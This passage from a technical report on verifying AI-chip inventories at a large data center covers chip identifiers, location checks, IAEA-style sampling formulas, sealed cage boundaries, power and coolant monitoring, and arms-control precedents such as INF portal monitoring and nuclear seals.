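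As Shavit notes, manufacturers often also store the serial number inside the chip, where software can read it. The operator's management software could list all 100,008 numbers without anyone opening a tray, but the operator controls that software and could make it list invented numbers instead. Similarly, counterfeiters already alter the firmware of old graphics cards so that the cards report the name of a newer model.

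**Cryptographic device keys** make this kind of lie harder. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key in a signed certificate. The inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number for each check. The chip signs this number with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. Because the random number changes each time, a recording of an old answer is useless. In remote attestation, the chip signs a description of its firmware along with the random number, so the inspector also learns what software the chip started with.

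A correct signature proves only that something with access to the key has just answered, since a dummy in the slot in front of the inspector could relay the question elsewhere. The inspector also has to trust that the manufacturer kept no copies of the keys and issued no certificates for chips that don't exist. That trust is hard to justify if the manufacturer and the operator belong to the same state, as they might in the United States or China.

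Someone might also extract a key. Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally think unlimited physical access is enough to undermine a chip's attestation. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, likewise warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Shavit argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. This seems right if the chip stays in place, but an operator who has extracted the key could remove the chip and leave a small computer that signs with that key. Inspectors would then find the substitution by opening the tray, but not by sending more electronic queries.

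**Physically unclonable functions** are circuits whose behavior depends on small, random differences in manufacturing. For example, when certain memory cells receive power, each tends to settle at 0 or 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. An inspectorate could record a chip's responses once and compare them later. Alternatively, the chip could use the pattern to rebuild its private key at each start, which leaves no stored key for an attacker to find when the power is off.

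Despite their name, some physical unclonable functions can be imitated. Researchers have learned to predict the responses of some designs after recording enough of them. A dummy could also relay the inspectors' challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere and return its response. Inspectors must take the first reading from a chip they know to be genuine, or they could register a dummy that later checks would keep accepting. For the accelerators at the illustrative site, inspectors would need the manufacturer to build in such a circuit or give them access to an existing one.

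**Applied tags** are labels that inspectors attach themselves. A plain barcode is easy to copy, but a tag of clear resin filled with reflective particles is much harder, because the particles set in a random pattern that inspectors can photograph and compare. American weapons laboratories developed these tags to verify limits on missiles. An AI chip runs hot and its cold plate leaves little room for a tag, so the tag would probably go on the tray. It would then identify only the tray, and inspectors would need a seal on the tray's cover to know that the four accelerators inside had not been swapped.

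| Identifier | What a match proves | Does someone have to open the tray? | What inspectors have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | The object carries the listed marking | Yes, to read the marking on the chip; no, for the tray's label | That nobody has copied or moved the marking |
| Device key with attestation | Something with access to the listed key answered just now | No, but the chip needs power and a data connection | The manufacturer's key records, the chip's resistance to extraction, and the connection to that slot |
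| Physically unclonable function | The response matches the one recorded from the original chip | No, if the chip has a suitable interface | The first reading, the secrecy of recorded responses, and the circuit's resistance to imitation |
| Applied tag | The tagged object is the one inspectors tagged | Yes, for a tag inside; no, for one on the tray's front | The tag's attachment, the reference image and the seal on the tray |

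The most practical way to take the first inventory is probably to query the device key of every running chip and then open a random sample of trays. Once the equipment is in place, querying 100,008 keys is mainly a computing job. A dummy that answers correctly is exposed only if its tray is in the sample, so the sample size matters a great deal.

### What a location check can add

An inspector can also use a device key to check roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signed answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the key is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays, or an operator deliberately slowing the reply, can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. With several servers, an inspector could establish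 that a chip is not in a particular country.

Locating chips by timing a signal's round trip is too imprecise for an inventory. Moving a chip to a warehouse three kilometres away would add about 0.02 milliseconds at the speed of light, and ordinary variations in network traffic can easily exceed that. The check also locates the chip's key rather than the chip itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Stored chips don't respond, so an inspector cannot tell a crated chip from a stolen one that is switched off.

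Location checks are more useful between visits. CNAS cites a reported case in which a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia to buy 2,400 AI chips, kept them in a data center there long enough to satisfy inspectors, and then sent them to China. A monthly location check might have revealed the move, or at least that the chips had stopped responding.

The technology is still in early use. In December 2024, CNAS considered country-level checks ready to implement, although officials then had no reliable way to know who held a chip after export. The same year, Wasil and colleagues cautioned that methods relying on special hardware might need more research and that nobody had yet shown how well some of them work in practice. A year later, Nvidia described software that customers can choose to install and that can estimate where their chips are.

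Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require location verification on exported advanced chips. Like other export controls, it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, so an international inspectorate would need its own right to send location queries and see the answers.

### How many chips to examine

Inspectors can query every running chip electronically, but opening trays and running performance tests takes technicians' time. For these checks they need to know how small a sample will do. The IAEA's basic formula is

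$$n \approx N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in the group, $n$ is the number to examine, and $d$ is the number of defective items (missing or replaced by a dummy) that inspectors want to be able to detect. $\beta$ is the accepted chance that inspectors examine the sample and find none of the defective items, so the detection probability is $1-\beta$.

To derive it, pick one of the defective chips. If inspectors choose $n$ of the $N$ chips at random, this chip has a chance of $n/N$ of being in the sample and a chance of $1-n/N$ of escaping. If the $d$ defective chips escaped independently of each other, the chance that all of them escape would be

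$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{d}$$

Setting this equal to $\beta$, taking the $d$-th root of both sides and solving for $n$ gives the formula. It slightly overestimates the number of checks needed, which errs on the safe side, because the chips are not quite independent. If the sample misses one chip, all $n$ checks fall among the other $N-1$, so the sample is slightly less likely to miss the next.

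The illustrative site has $N = 100{,}008$ chips, and a 95% chance of detection means $\beta = 0.05$. If 1,000 chips are defective, $0.05^{1/1000}$ is about 0.99701, and inspectors have to examine 300 chips. If 100 are defective, they have to examine 2,952. The next table adds the IAEA's usual low, medium and high verification levels of 20%, 50% and 90%.

| Defective chips | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection |
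|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 70 | 231 | 300 |
| 100 | 223 | 691 | 2,277 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 2,207 | 6,698 | 20,569 | 25,889 |

For 95% detection, $n \approx 3N/d$ is a good approximation as long as the sample is a small part of the site. Inspectors are looking for a fixed number of chips, so if the site grows tenfold and the goal stays at 100 chips, the sample has to grow tenfold too. This differs from an opinion poll, which needs roughly the same number of respondents in a small country as in a large one because it estimates a percentage.

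Baker arrives at nearly the same answer by a different route:

$$n = F \times \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-M/N)}$$

In this version, $p$ is the detection probability, $M$ is the number of chips needed for a serious violation (the $d$ above), and $F$ is the number of inventories a year. Baker assumes that inspectors draw one chip at a time and put it back before the next draw. Each draw misses with probability $1-M/N$, so all $n$ draws miss with probability $(1-M/N)^n$. For a single inventory with a 95% chance of detection, inspectors would need to examine 299 chips if 1,000 are defective and 2,995 if 100 are. Under the starting goal of a 90% chance of detecting 103 chips every 90 days, four inventories a year would require about 8,900 examinations in total, equal to 9% of the site's chips.

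Shavit's formula looks more complicated because it is meant to catch chips that are still on site but have taken part in a forbidden training run:

$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1-\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)\right)} \times \frac{T_m}{T}$$

The owner has $C$ chips, each able to perform $a$ operations a day. The forbidden run takes $H$ operations over $T$ days, so it needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips. That minimum is a fraction $H/(aTC)$ of the owner's chips, which is Baker's $M/N$. Inspectors examine $s$ chips in every monitoring period of $T_m$ days.

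The term with $e$ comes from the snapshots that Shavit's inspectors look for as evidence. In the proposal, each chip's firmware saves a snapshot of the model in its memory at random times, on average $f$ times a day. A chip that took part in the run may by chance have saved none during the monitoring period. With an average of one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, the chance that it saved at least one is $1-e^{-3}$, or 95%. Inspectors can detect a missing chip without a snapshot, so for a count of missing chips this term becomes 1. The last factor, $T_m/T$, divides the work among all the inspections during a long run. If the run lasts exactly one monitoring period, this factor is also 1, and Shavit's formula reduces to Baker's for a single inventory.

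Shavit calculates how many examinations a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden run by an owner with 100,000 H100s, about as many chips as the illustrative site has. A run the size of PaLM, a 2022 Google language model trained with about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, would require 2,980 examinations, and a run 50 times larger would require 60. The owner gains little by running fewer chips for longer, because each chip then goes through more inspections. Shavit estimates that this increases the chance of evasion by less than 5%.

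### Checking whole racks

The result of sampling racks instead of chips depends heavily on how the operator has distributed the dummies. Sampling racks is appealing because an inspector who has disconnected a rack for testing might as well test all 72 accelerators in it.

Suppose again that 1,000 of the chips are dummies. If the operator has put one in each of 1,000 racks, most of the site's 1,389 racks contain a dummy. The IAEA formula asks for five racks, and an exact calculation shows that three would do. But 1,000 dummies also fit into 14 racks. Inspectors then have to find one of 14 bad racks among 1,389, and for a 95% chance they need to check

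$$n \approx 1{,}389\left(1-0.05^{1/14}\right) \approx 268$$

The operator chooses how to arrange the dummies and the inspectors don't know the arrangement, so they have to plan for the one that is hardest to find. If they planned for scattered dummies and checked five racks, they would have only about a 5% chance of catching an operator who had filled 14 racks with dummies. The IAEA builds this into its definition of $d$, the smallest number of defective items that could account for the goal amount. For racks, $d$ is 1,000 divided by 72, rounded up to 14.

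| Unit sampled | Units at the site | Fewest units that can hold 1,000 dummies | Units to check | Chips examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100,008 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Tray | 25,002 | 250 | 298 | 1,192 |
| Rack | 1,389 | 14 | 268 | 19,296 |

The number of units to check hardly changes between the first row and the last, but the number of chips examined rises 64-fold. A random sample of 300 single chips would be spread over about 270 racks, so checking whole racks saves almost no walking. Checking whole racks makes sense only if testing a rack takes about as much effort as testing one chip in it, which may be true for a performance test but not for a check that involves removing cold plates.

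Sampling whole racks looks even worse when the goal is to detect fewer dummies. A hundred dummies fit into two racks, and inspectors would need to check 1,079 of the 1,389 racks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two, so they might as well check every rack.

Other evidence can limit the operator's choice of how to arrange the dummies. Fourteen racks of inert dummies would draw almost no power, while 14 working racks draw about 1.7 megawatts. The operator could imitate the load by putting heaters in the dummies, but heaters can't do the computation that a performance test requires. If inspectors gave every rack a short performance test, they would probably find concentrated dummies quickly, and the operator would have to spread them thinly. Sampling single chips works equally well whether the dummies are concentrated or spread out.

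### When a dummy passes the test

These sample sizes all assume that inspectors recognize a dummy whenever they examine one. The IAEA distinguishes the selection probability, which is the chance that a defective item gets into the sample, from the identification probability, which is the chance that the measurement then shows it to be defective. Detection requires both selection and identification, and the agency notes that the detection probability it achieves can be lower than the one it planned for.

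Let $q$ be the chance that the test exposes a dummy. If the test errs at random, the sample has to grow by a factor of $1/q$:

$$n \approx \frac{N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)}{q}$$

If a test catches half of all dummies, the sample needed to detect 1,000 defective chips would double from 300 to about 600, which would be inconvenient but manageable.

However, the errors are unlikely to be random. A radiation detector may miss a defect because of statistical noise and catch it on the next attempt. An operator who builds dummies would design them to pass the inspectors' test, try them out in private and then make a thousand copies. If one passes, they probably all pass, so inspectors could examine every chip at the site without finding a dummy.

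In that case, examining more chips cannot make up for a flawed test. If there is a 10% chance that the operator has a dummy that always passes, the chance of detection is at most 90%, even if inspectors examine all 100,008 chips. A claim of 95% detection based on 300 examinations would be wrong, even though its arithmetic was correct.

The best remedy is to use tests that fail for different reasons. The IAEA often divides its total sample among two or three methods and uses the most precise one on the fewest items. At the illustrative site, inspectors might open 2,952 trays, check the markings and device key of one accelerator in each, and choose 300 of these accelerators for a performance test and close physical examination. If the site held 100 crude dummies, the larger sample would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the dummies could pass the first check but not the second,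 the 300 deeper examinations would give a 95% chance of finding at least one if there were 1,000, but only about a 26% chance if there were 100.

Inspectors should publish two detection probabilities for the first inventory, one for crude dummies and one for convincing ones. They should also invite outside specialists to build the best dummy they can and try to get it past the tests, before the operator has a reason to do the same.

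## Choosing the sealed boundary in a data center that must be cooled

After the first inventory, inspectors need a boundary around the chips that nobody can cross without leaving a trace. Unlike a storage cask, a running rack doesn't come with one. Inspectors could draw it around each tray, each rack, a caged group of racks, a hall or the whole building. Their choice determines how many seals they need and how many chips they must recheck when a seal fails.

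### Five possible boundaries

To compare them, suppose the illustrative site has six halls, its racks stand in 174 groups of eight (the last has only five), and technicians do one job a month in each rack. Real repair rates vary with the hardware, so the monthly figure is only for comparison. The door counts for the halls and the building are guesses.

| Boundary | Openings to seal or watch | How often work crosses one such boundary | Chips in doubt if it fails | What inspectors outside cannot see |
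|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 25,002 covers | Every 18 months or less often | 4 | The accelerators and their markings |
| Rack | 2,778 (front and back of each rack) | Once a month | 72 | The trays, if the doors are solid |
| Cage of eight racks | 348 (two doors per cage) | Twice a week | 576 | Swaps between racks, if the walls are solid |
| Hall | 24 (four doors per hall) | Eight times a day | About 16,700 | Moves between cages |
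| Building exit | About 10 doors and loading bays | All day | 100,008 | Everything that happens inside |

If each job required inspectors to recheck every chip behind the boundary, the number of rechecks a month would be the number of jobs multiplied by the number of chips behind each boundary. At 1,389 jobs a month, inspectors would make fewer than 6,000 rechecks with sealed trays, about 100,000 with sealed racks, about 800,000 with sealed cages and about 23 million with sealed halls.

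A seal on a tray's cover shows only that nobody has opened the tray. A technician could still carry the whole tray away with the seal intact, which weakens what otherwise seems a strong case for sealing trays. According to Lenovo's *Install compute tray*, handles on the tray's front lock it in place. Tying each tray to its rack would take another 25,002 seals, and technicians would break one each time they swapped a tray.

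The larger boundaries are practical only if an opening doesn't force a full recheck. Inspectors can do a partial check if checks at a second boundary, farther out, would have detected anything that left. After work in a cage, for instance, they might count the cage's 144 compute trays and read the labels, and rely on checks at the building exit to show that no chips left. For chips in unpowered storage, the hall would be a good boundary on its own, because hardly anyone would need to enter.

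### Air, coolant, power and fiber

Lenovo, a computer maker, publishes a guide to the GB300 NVL72, a newer version of the rack at the illustrative site with the same number of trays. It draws 135 kilowatts, with peaks up to 155. Liquid carries away about 90% of the heat and air the other 10%. One equation covers both:

$$P = \rho c \times Q \times \Delta T$$

$P$ is the heat removed per second, $Q$ is the volume of air or liquid that flows past per second, and $\Delta T$ is how much the air or liquid warms up. The product $\rho c$, the heat needed to warm a unit volume by one degree, is about 3,500 times larger for water than for air.

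**Air.** Eight racks give off about 108 kilowatts of heat to the air, as much as 54 two-kilowatt room heaters, so a cage with no openings for air would quickly overheat. If the air warms by 15 degrees on its way through, the cage needs about 6 cubic metres per second. The racks are 60 centimetres wide and 2.3 metres high, so a row of eight has a front of 11 square metres. Air could pass through a fixed grille of that size at walking pace or slower, so nobody would have to open the grille to cool the racks.

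Each rack needs 59 litres of coolant a minute if the coolant arrives at 25°C, and 177 litres if it arrives at 45°C. Hoses connect the rack to a coolant distribution unit, which pumps the liquid and passes its heat to the building's water. According to Lenovo, this unit can stand in the rack or in the row beside it. The row is better for custody because technicians can then work on the pumps and heat exchangers without entering the cage. At a flow speed of 2 metres per second, the supply and return pipes for eight racks would each need an inner diameter of 7 to 12 centimetres.

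**Power.** Heavy cables called whips carry alternating current from a remote panel to the power shelves, according to *Hardware*, a page in Nvidia's DGX GB200 guide. With eight shelves per rack, 64 whips would enter each cage. The panel can stay outside the cage. The main switch should also be outside, because the service manual for the same rack (Nvidia, 2025) requires a readily accessible disconnect for the whole rack, and nobody should have to break a seal to cut the power in an emergency.

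**Fiber.** Each compute tray has four ports for the cluster network and up to four more for storage and management, for a total of up to 144 per rack, or 1,152 per cage. A loose bundle of that many cables would need a large hole in the cage wall. A fixed panel of sockets in the wall would be safer, with permanent cables on the inside and cables the operator can change on the outside.

### What technicians still have to reach

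An operator can't move every part that needs servicing outside the rack. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* lists 15 kinds of serviceable part in the rack, ten of which only trained technicians may replace. Nvidia's manual allows customers to replace only three kinds, all inside the rack: power supplies, the modules that manage the power shelves, and cache drives.

| Part | Who replaces it | Where it could go |
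|---|---|---|
| Power supplies and power-shelf controllers | Customer, while the rack runs | Inside the cage |
| Cache drives | Customer, after switching off the tray in Nvidia's procedure | Inside |
| Compute trays and switch trays | Trained technician | Inside |
| Coolant manifold, bus bar and cable cartridges | Trained technician, from the rear | Inside |
| Leak tray under the rack | Trained technician | Inside |
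| Coolant distribution unit | Operator's cooling staff | Outside, in the row |
| Power panel and main switch | Operator's electricians | Outside |
| Fiber connections to the rest of the cluster | Operator's network staff | Outside, at the wall panel |

Replacing a broken power supply doesn't involve handling an AI chip, but it requires opening the same door as removing a tray. Manufacturers could reduce these openings by putting the power supplies in a separate compartment with its own door. Nvidia's rack has spare power supplies, so operators may also be able to postpone small jobs and do several in one visit.

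The cage doors must be large enough for service equipment. A compute tray weighs 29 kilograms, and Lenovo requires a service lift on site. Some jobs also involve an air compressor, a pump and two 30-litre coolant tanks. Lenovo's *Install an NVLink switch tray to the rack* adds a nitrogen supply, which technicians connect to the tray. The cage needs aisles in front of and behind the racks, because trays come out at the front and the manifolds and cables are at the back. People inside must also be able to get out without a key, so they may break a seal when they leave during a fire alarm.

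### How small a hole has to be

START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, offers a useful rule for openings. Its inspectors often had to decide whether a vehicle or building could hold such a weapon. The treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects* allowed the host to let them measure the space and the ways into it. If either was too small for a missile or other listed item, the inspectors had no right to look further, so the host did not have to reveal what was inside.

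For a data center, the obvious item is the compute tray, which measures 438 by 44 by 766 millimetres. It cannot fit through a round hole less than 44 centimetres across, so nobody could remove one through the coolant pipes. But a tray could slide lengthwise through a cable slot 45 centimetres long and 5 centimetres high, which has only about a seventh of the area of a 44-centimetre round hole. Inspectors should therefore limit the shape of an opening as well as its area.

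But the rule works less well for chips than for missiles, because nobody could take a missile apart and carry it out in pieces small enough to escape notice. Each compute tray contains two boards with two accelerators each, and a single accelerator is only several centimetres across. Someone with enough time inside the cage could dismantle a tray and pass the parts through a gap too small for the whole tray. A grille with one-centimetre openings would prevent this and still let enough air through. Pipes and power cables would need close-fitting collars in a metal plate that nobody can remove from outside without damage.

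### Building the cage

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes the closest published design, a sheet-metal enclosure around eight Blackwell racks. The enclosure has maintenance doors and covers at least five sides, with the floor as an optional sixth. Cables, coolant and air pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. The design is meant to stop hidden communication, so it goes beyond what custody requires.

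MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack unit, about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks at $4 million each. For 174 cages, that comes to between $6 million and $26 million. Much of this would pay for power filters and radio equipment that a custody cage doesn't need. The estimate is only a rough guide because it leaves out guards and inspections, and nobody has yet reported building the design.

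For custody alone, steel mesh would be better than sheet metal. Inspectors could count tray fronts from the aisle without opening a door, and cameras could film through the mesh from outside. If an agreement also required blocking covert signals, the walls would have to be solid, and some cameras would have to go inside.

Either kind of wall can be cut. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) points out that a seal on an opening gives no evidence of someone drilling through the side. The enclosure itself therefore has to show damage. The IAEA powder-coats its equipment cabinets to make repairs easier to spot, and on anodized aluminium a cut exposes bare metal. Reflective particles embedded in the material work well on a small seal but would be impractical to check across a whole wall or even a large cabinet panel.

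The large surface area makes visual checks difficult. MIRI's enclosure has about 68 square metres of panels, so 174 enclosures would have nearly 12,000 square metres, more than one and a half football pitches. Carts and lifts will scratch the panels in ordinary use, and inspectors may not be able to see the backs and undersides. Smartt and Gastelum regard active monitoring and measuring instruments as more effective for large enclosures, though these usually need power. At the illustrative site, inspectors could examine a random sample of panels closely and use sensors or cameras for the rest.

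### Comparing the building with its plans

Even a perfect seal on the front door won't detect anything removed through a hidden second door. Nuclear inspectors address this problem through design information verification. The state describes the facility to the IAEA, including its layout and how material moves through it, and inspectors compare the description with the building. They can repeat the comparison throughout the facility's life, because the building may change.

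The data center's operator would hand over floor plans, wiring diagrams, pipe diagrams and a list of every opening in the walls, floors and ceilings. Inspectors would measure each room and compare the total with the building's outside dimensions. If a hall is 60 metres long outside but its rooms and walls add up to 53, the operator would have to explain the other seven. The inspectors would also follow each large cable and pipe to its end, and ask about any pipe that disappears into a supposedly solid wall. A laser scan of the hall would make later changes easier to find.

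The hidden space could be quite small, because the goal quantity of 103 chips fits into two racks with a combined footprint of 1.3 square metres. A large storeroom would hold the racks and leave room to work on them. Someone could also hide unlisted trays inside a declared rack. Lenovo's rack has 48 slots, and the trays, switches and eight power shelves fill 37 of them. A coolant unit may take up some of the other 11, and blank panels cover the rest, so inspectors should look behind the panels.

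Safeguards by design would help here too. Whitlock (2024), in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design*, lists wall brackets, cable conduits and places to attach a seal among the features that cost little early in the design but much more once it is final. Planning also reduces accidents, such as a worker blocking a camera or damaging a seal. Whitlock, who works at the IAEA, stresses that this approach is voluntary and doesn't replace a state's duty to provide design information. A data center agreement should likewise make it compulsory to provide the design plans.

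### Following the power and the heat

Two hidden racks would still need about 170 kilowatts to run 103 chips, and almost all of that power would turn into heat. Inspectors can use the power draw and heat to look for equipment missing from the plans.

The simplest method is to compare a site's electricity use with what its declared racks should need. It is also the weakest, because a rack's power draw depends on its workload. If the declared racks run at 80% of their maximum power on average, the site uses 33 megawatts less than it could. An operator could run 278 undeclared racks on that difference and claim that the declared ones were running at their maximum.

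A better method is to put a meter on every declared feed and on the main supply to each hall:

$$P_{\text{unexplained}} = P_{\text{hall}} - \sum P_{\text{declared feeds}} - P_{\text{losses}}$$

The workload no longer matters, since both sides of the comparison rise and fall with it, but measurement error remains. A meter accurate to 0.2% could be wrong by 330 kilowatts across the 167-megawatt site, enough to hide twice the load of 103 chips. In one hall of about 28 megawatts, the same meter would be wrong by at most 56 kilowatts, less than half a rack's load. The hall meter should sit after the backup power system, whose losses could otherwise be larger than the load the inspectors are looking for.

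An operator could get around the meters by running the hidden racks on a separate generator. Cooling records can help reveal those racks if they share the building's coolant. Lenovo specifies a flow of 59 litres of water a minute for one GB300 rack with a 25°C supply, and the rack would warm that water by about 30 degrees. Flow measurements are usually less precise than electrical ones, so they work better as a second check than as a replacement. A separate generator with a separate cooler would avoid both checks, but it would need pipes, fuel and a place to release the heat, all of which inspectors should notice when they compare the building with its plans.

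Mixed equipment weakens the inference considerably. Suppose a hall also contains 2 megawatts of air-cooled storage and ordinary servers, whose load varies by 20%. That 400-kilowatt variation could hide 33 older servers holding 261 H100s, enough to finish the banned training run of $10^{24}$ operations in 90 days. Separate meters wouldn't expose the hidden servers, because they would be plugged into a declared feed. The remedy is to keep other equipment out of the AI halls as far as possible and to inspect any racks of it that remain.

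*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is probably difficult to tell from power use what a chip is computing when a capable state wants to disguise it. Using power data to detect undeclared equipment is easier, provided that the inspectors control the meters and the plan shows every power feed.

### What arms inspectors did at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, let the United States and the Soviet Union each monitor the exits of one missile plant in the other country. From July 1988, each side could station up to 30 inspectors there, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

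The American inspectors went to a plant in Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left in similar canisters and railcars. One difference was the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25. The inspectors could weigh and measure railcars large enough to hold a banned missile and make an image of the contents. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have it opened.

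Soviet inspectors did a similar job at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they watched departing traffic, patrolled the fence and inspected vehicles carrying missile stages or cargo over 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter.

CargoScan, the American X-ray machine for railcars, was still not working in June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect. Soviet officials had to approve its documents and procedures, and Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings. In March 1990, a dispute over whether CargoScan was ready led to what The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the "Votkinsk missile crisis". An AI agreement that depends on special scanners should therefore include a simpler procedure to use until they work.

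START set out the routine in more detail. The host had to give at least 30 minutes' notice before any vehicle or object large enough to hold a missile reached the main gate, or portal, and declare whether it held one. Monitors could look inside and read the unique identifier on any missile used on mobile launchers. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists their equipment, which included cameras, infrared beams, scales, magnetic sensors and measuring rods. Smaller vehicles could leave without further inspection. Other road exits had their own sensors, and any vehicle above the size limit had to go to the portal. The Soviet side could also run a sensor cable along the perimeter fence to show monitors where someone had broken through.

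Most of this would transfer to a data center, including the advance declaration, the single exit for large items and the reading of identifiers. But a chip fits in a toolbox or a coat pocket, so the size limit would not transfer, and monitors would have to scan small bags as well as trucks. They would also have to check arrivals, which mattered less at a missile plant, because an operator who wants to replace real chips with dummies has to bring in the dummies first.

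### A layout for the illustrative site

Eight-rack cages and a monitored building exit seem to be the best combination for the illustrative site. Each of the 174 cages would have mesh walls, a mesh roof, and two sealed doors, one to the front aisle and one to the rear. Coolant units, power panels and the changeable fiber connections would stay outside. The cages would need 348 door seals, an eighth as many as sealing every rack separately. MIRI's design also groups racks in eights, following one of Nvidia's standard layouts, so many operators may already group their racks this way.

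Neither the cage boundary nor the exit check is enough by itself. A single cage holds 576 chips, more than five times the goal quantity of 103, while an exit check alone would let the operator rearrange chips throughout the building unseen. If the two worked independently, each would need only a 68% chance of detecting the removal of 103 chips for the pair to reach the 90% goal. Different teams should check the cages and the exit to keep the two as independent as possible.

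Spare trays need their own sealed store. Lenovo recommends keeping spares equal to at least 2% of the trays in use, or about 500 trays here. They would hold 2,000 chips, over 19 times the goal quantity, and inspectors would have to add them to the item list.

All goods would enter and leave through one loading bay. Each shipment would be declared 30 minutes ahead, and its contents and identifiers would be checked. If the operator replaces a fifth of the chips each year, about 14 trays would leave and 14 would arrive on an average day, which a small team could handle. Staff would leave through one door with an airport-style scanner. Emergency exits would have seals and alarms.

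The hardest theft to catch would be one by a technician with a legitimate job in a cage, who removes a board from a tray and carries it out among the tools. The operator can make this kind of theft more difficult by keeping the lifts, pumps, coolant tanks and toolboxes permanently inside the monitored area. Technicians would then have little reason to carry anything through the exit, and monitors could search whatever they did carry.

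## Applying and checking seals

The layout for the illustrative site leaves 348 cage doors to seal. When inspectors return, they check each seal's identity (whether it is the one they attached) and its integrity (whether anyone has opened it). A printed number can't establish identity because someone could print it on another seal, so each seal also has a signature, a random pattern that is very hard to reproduce.

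### How the main seals record entry

The seal that nuclear inspectors use most is the metal cap seal, which is about the size of a coin. The IAEA adopted it in 1966, modifying a seal that the US tax authority used, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013). An inspector passes a wire through the hasp, the metal fitting that would otherwise take a padlock, and snaps a copper cap onto a base to enclose the wire's ends. Before issuing the seal, IAEA staff in Vienna photograph the scratches and smears of solder inside the cap, which serve as its signature. At a later visit, an inspector examines the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff open it and compare the marks with the photograph.

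The materials cost about a dollar. But Heidi Smartt of Sandia told Nuclear Engineering International that examining the returned seals takes about two staff, and that their search for signs of tampering is relatively subjective. The result also comes after the inspector has left the site.

Inspectors can check the replacement, the field-verifiable passive seal (FVPS), on site. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into its surfaces, and needs no tools or batteries. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, an inspector attaches the seal, enters its location in a handheld reader and takes three reference photos. At the next visit, the inspector takes new photos with the reader and compares them with the old ones. When the IAEA demonstrated the seal, it explained that the reader also records who attached or checked it, where and when, details that inspectors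 used to track by hand.

The COBRA seal has a bundle of plastic optical fibers in place of the wire. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibers at random. When an inspector shines a light through the bundle, the cut and uncut fibers form a pattern of dark and bright points, which a camera records. A later photo should show the same pattern. Newer versions also have reflective particles in the body, which form a second random pattern. A COBRA seal costs about $100. In 2016 the IAEA was deploying about 2,000 a year, typically alongside metal cap seals to improve reliability.

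Unlike the other seals, the electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) records when someone opened it. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), it sends a pulse of light around a fiber loop about eight times a second. If the loop opens, the unit stores the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. People can open and close the seal repeatedly, and inspectors can read it remotely. If sensors in the housing detect someone trying to get at the electronics, the unit erases the secret keys it uses to authenticate its records, so it can no longer produce a record that inspectors would accept.

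Electronic seals can cost a few thousand dollars each. The IAEA has started to replace the EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, whose name presumably refers to asymmetric, or public-key, cryptography. The EOSS authenticates its data with a shared secret key, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. With public-key signatures, like those made with the chips' device keys, readers need only the public key to check a record. This would be valuable in an agreement between rivals, because the United States and China could both check the same seal and neither could forge its log. The IAEA already preferred a public-key system in its 1998 requirements for electronic seals.

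Laser mapping needs no attached device. A scanner measures part of a container's surface, often the weld that closes it, and produces a three-dimensional map of features such as pits, cracks and dents. Cutting and rewelding would change these features, so inspectors rescan the same area later and compare the maps. The map also identifies the container, as a seal's signature identifies the seal.

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, including more than 17,000 passive ones. It verified about the same number in 2009, when inspectors detached 19,662 seals and checked 8,532 in place. The agency planned to expand use of the FVPS from 2023 and eventually replace every metal cap seal. In August 2025 it still described this replacement as gradual. The new electronic seal was in use at eight facilities in four states, and the agency had finished designing a wireless version.

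### Closing a door and coming back to it

The IAEA treats a sealing system as three components: the enclosure, the wire or fiber that closes it, and the seal. Inspectors have to examine all three. An adaptation for a cage door at the illustrative site could go like this:

1. Inspectors verify the chips in the cage and make sure that nobody is inside.
2. They examine the walls, roof, floor, frame, hinges and hasp. They also photograph existing scratches, so that the next team doesn't mistake them for an attack.
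3. They thread the loop, close the seal and pull on the door to make sure that it can't open far enough to let a hand or a part through.
4. They record the seal's signature, its number, the door, the time and their names.
5. They send a copy of the record to the inspectorate's headquarters, where the operator can't change it.

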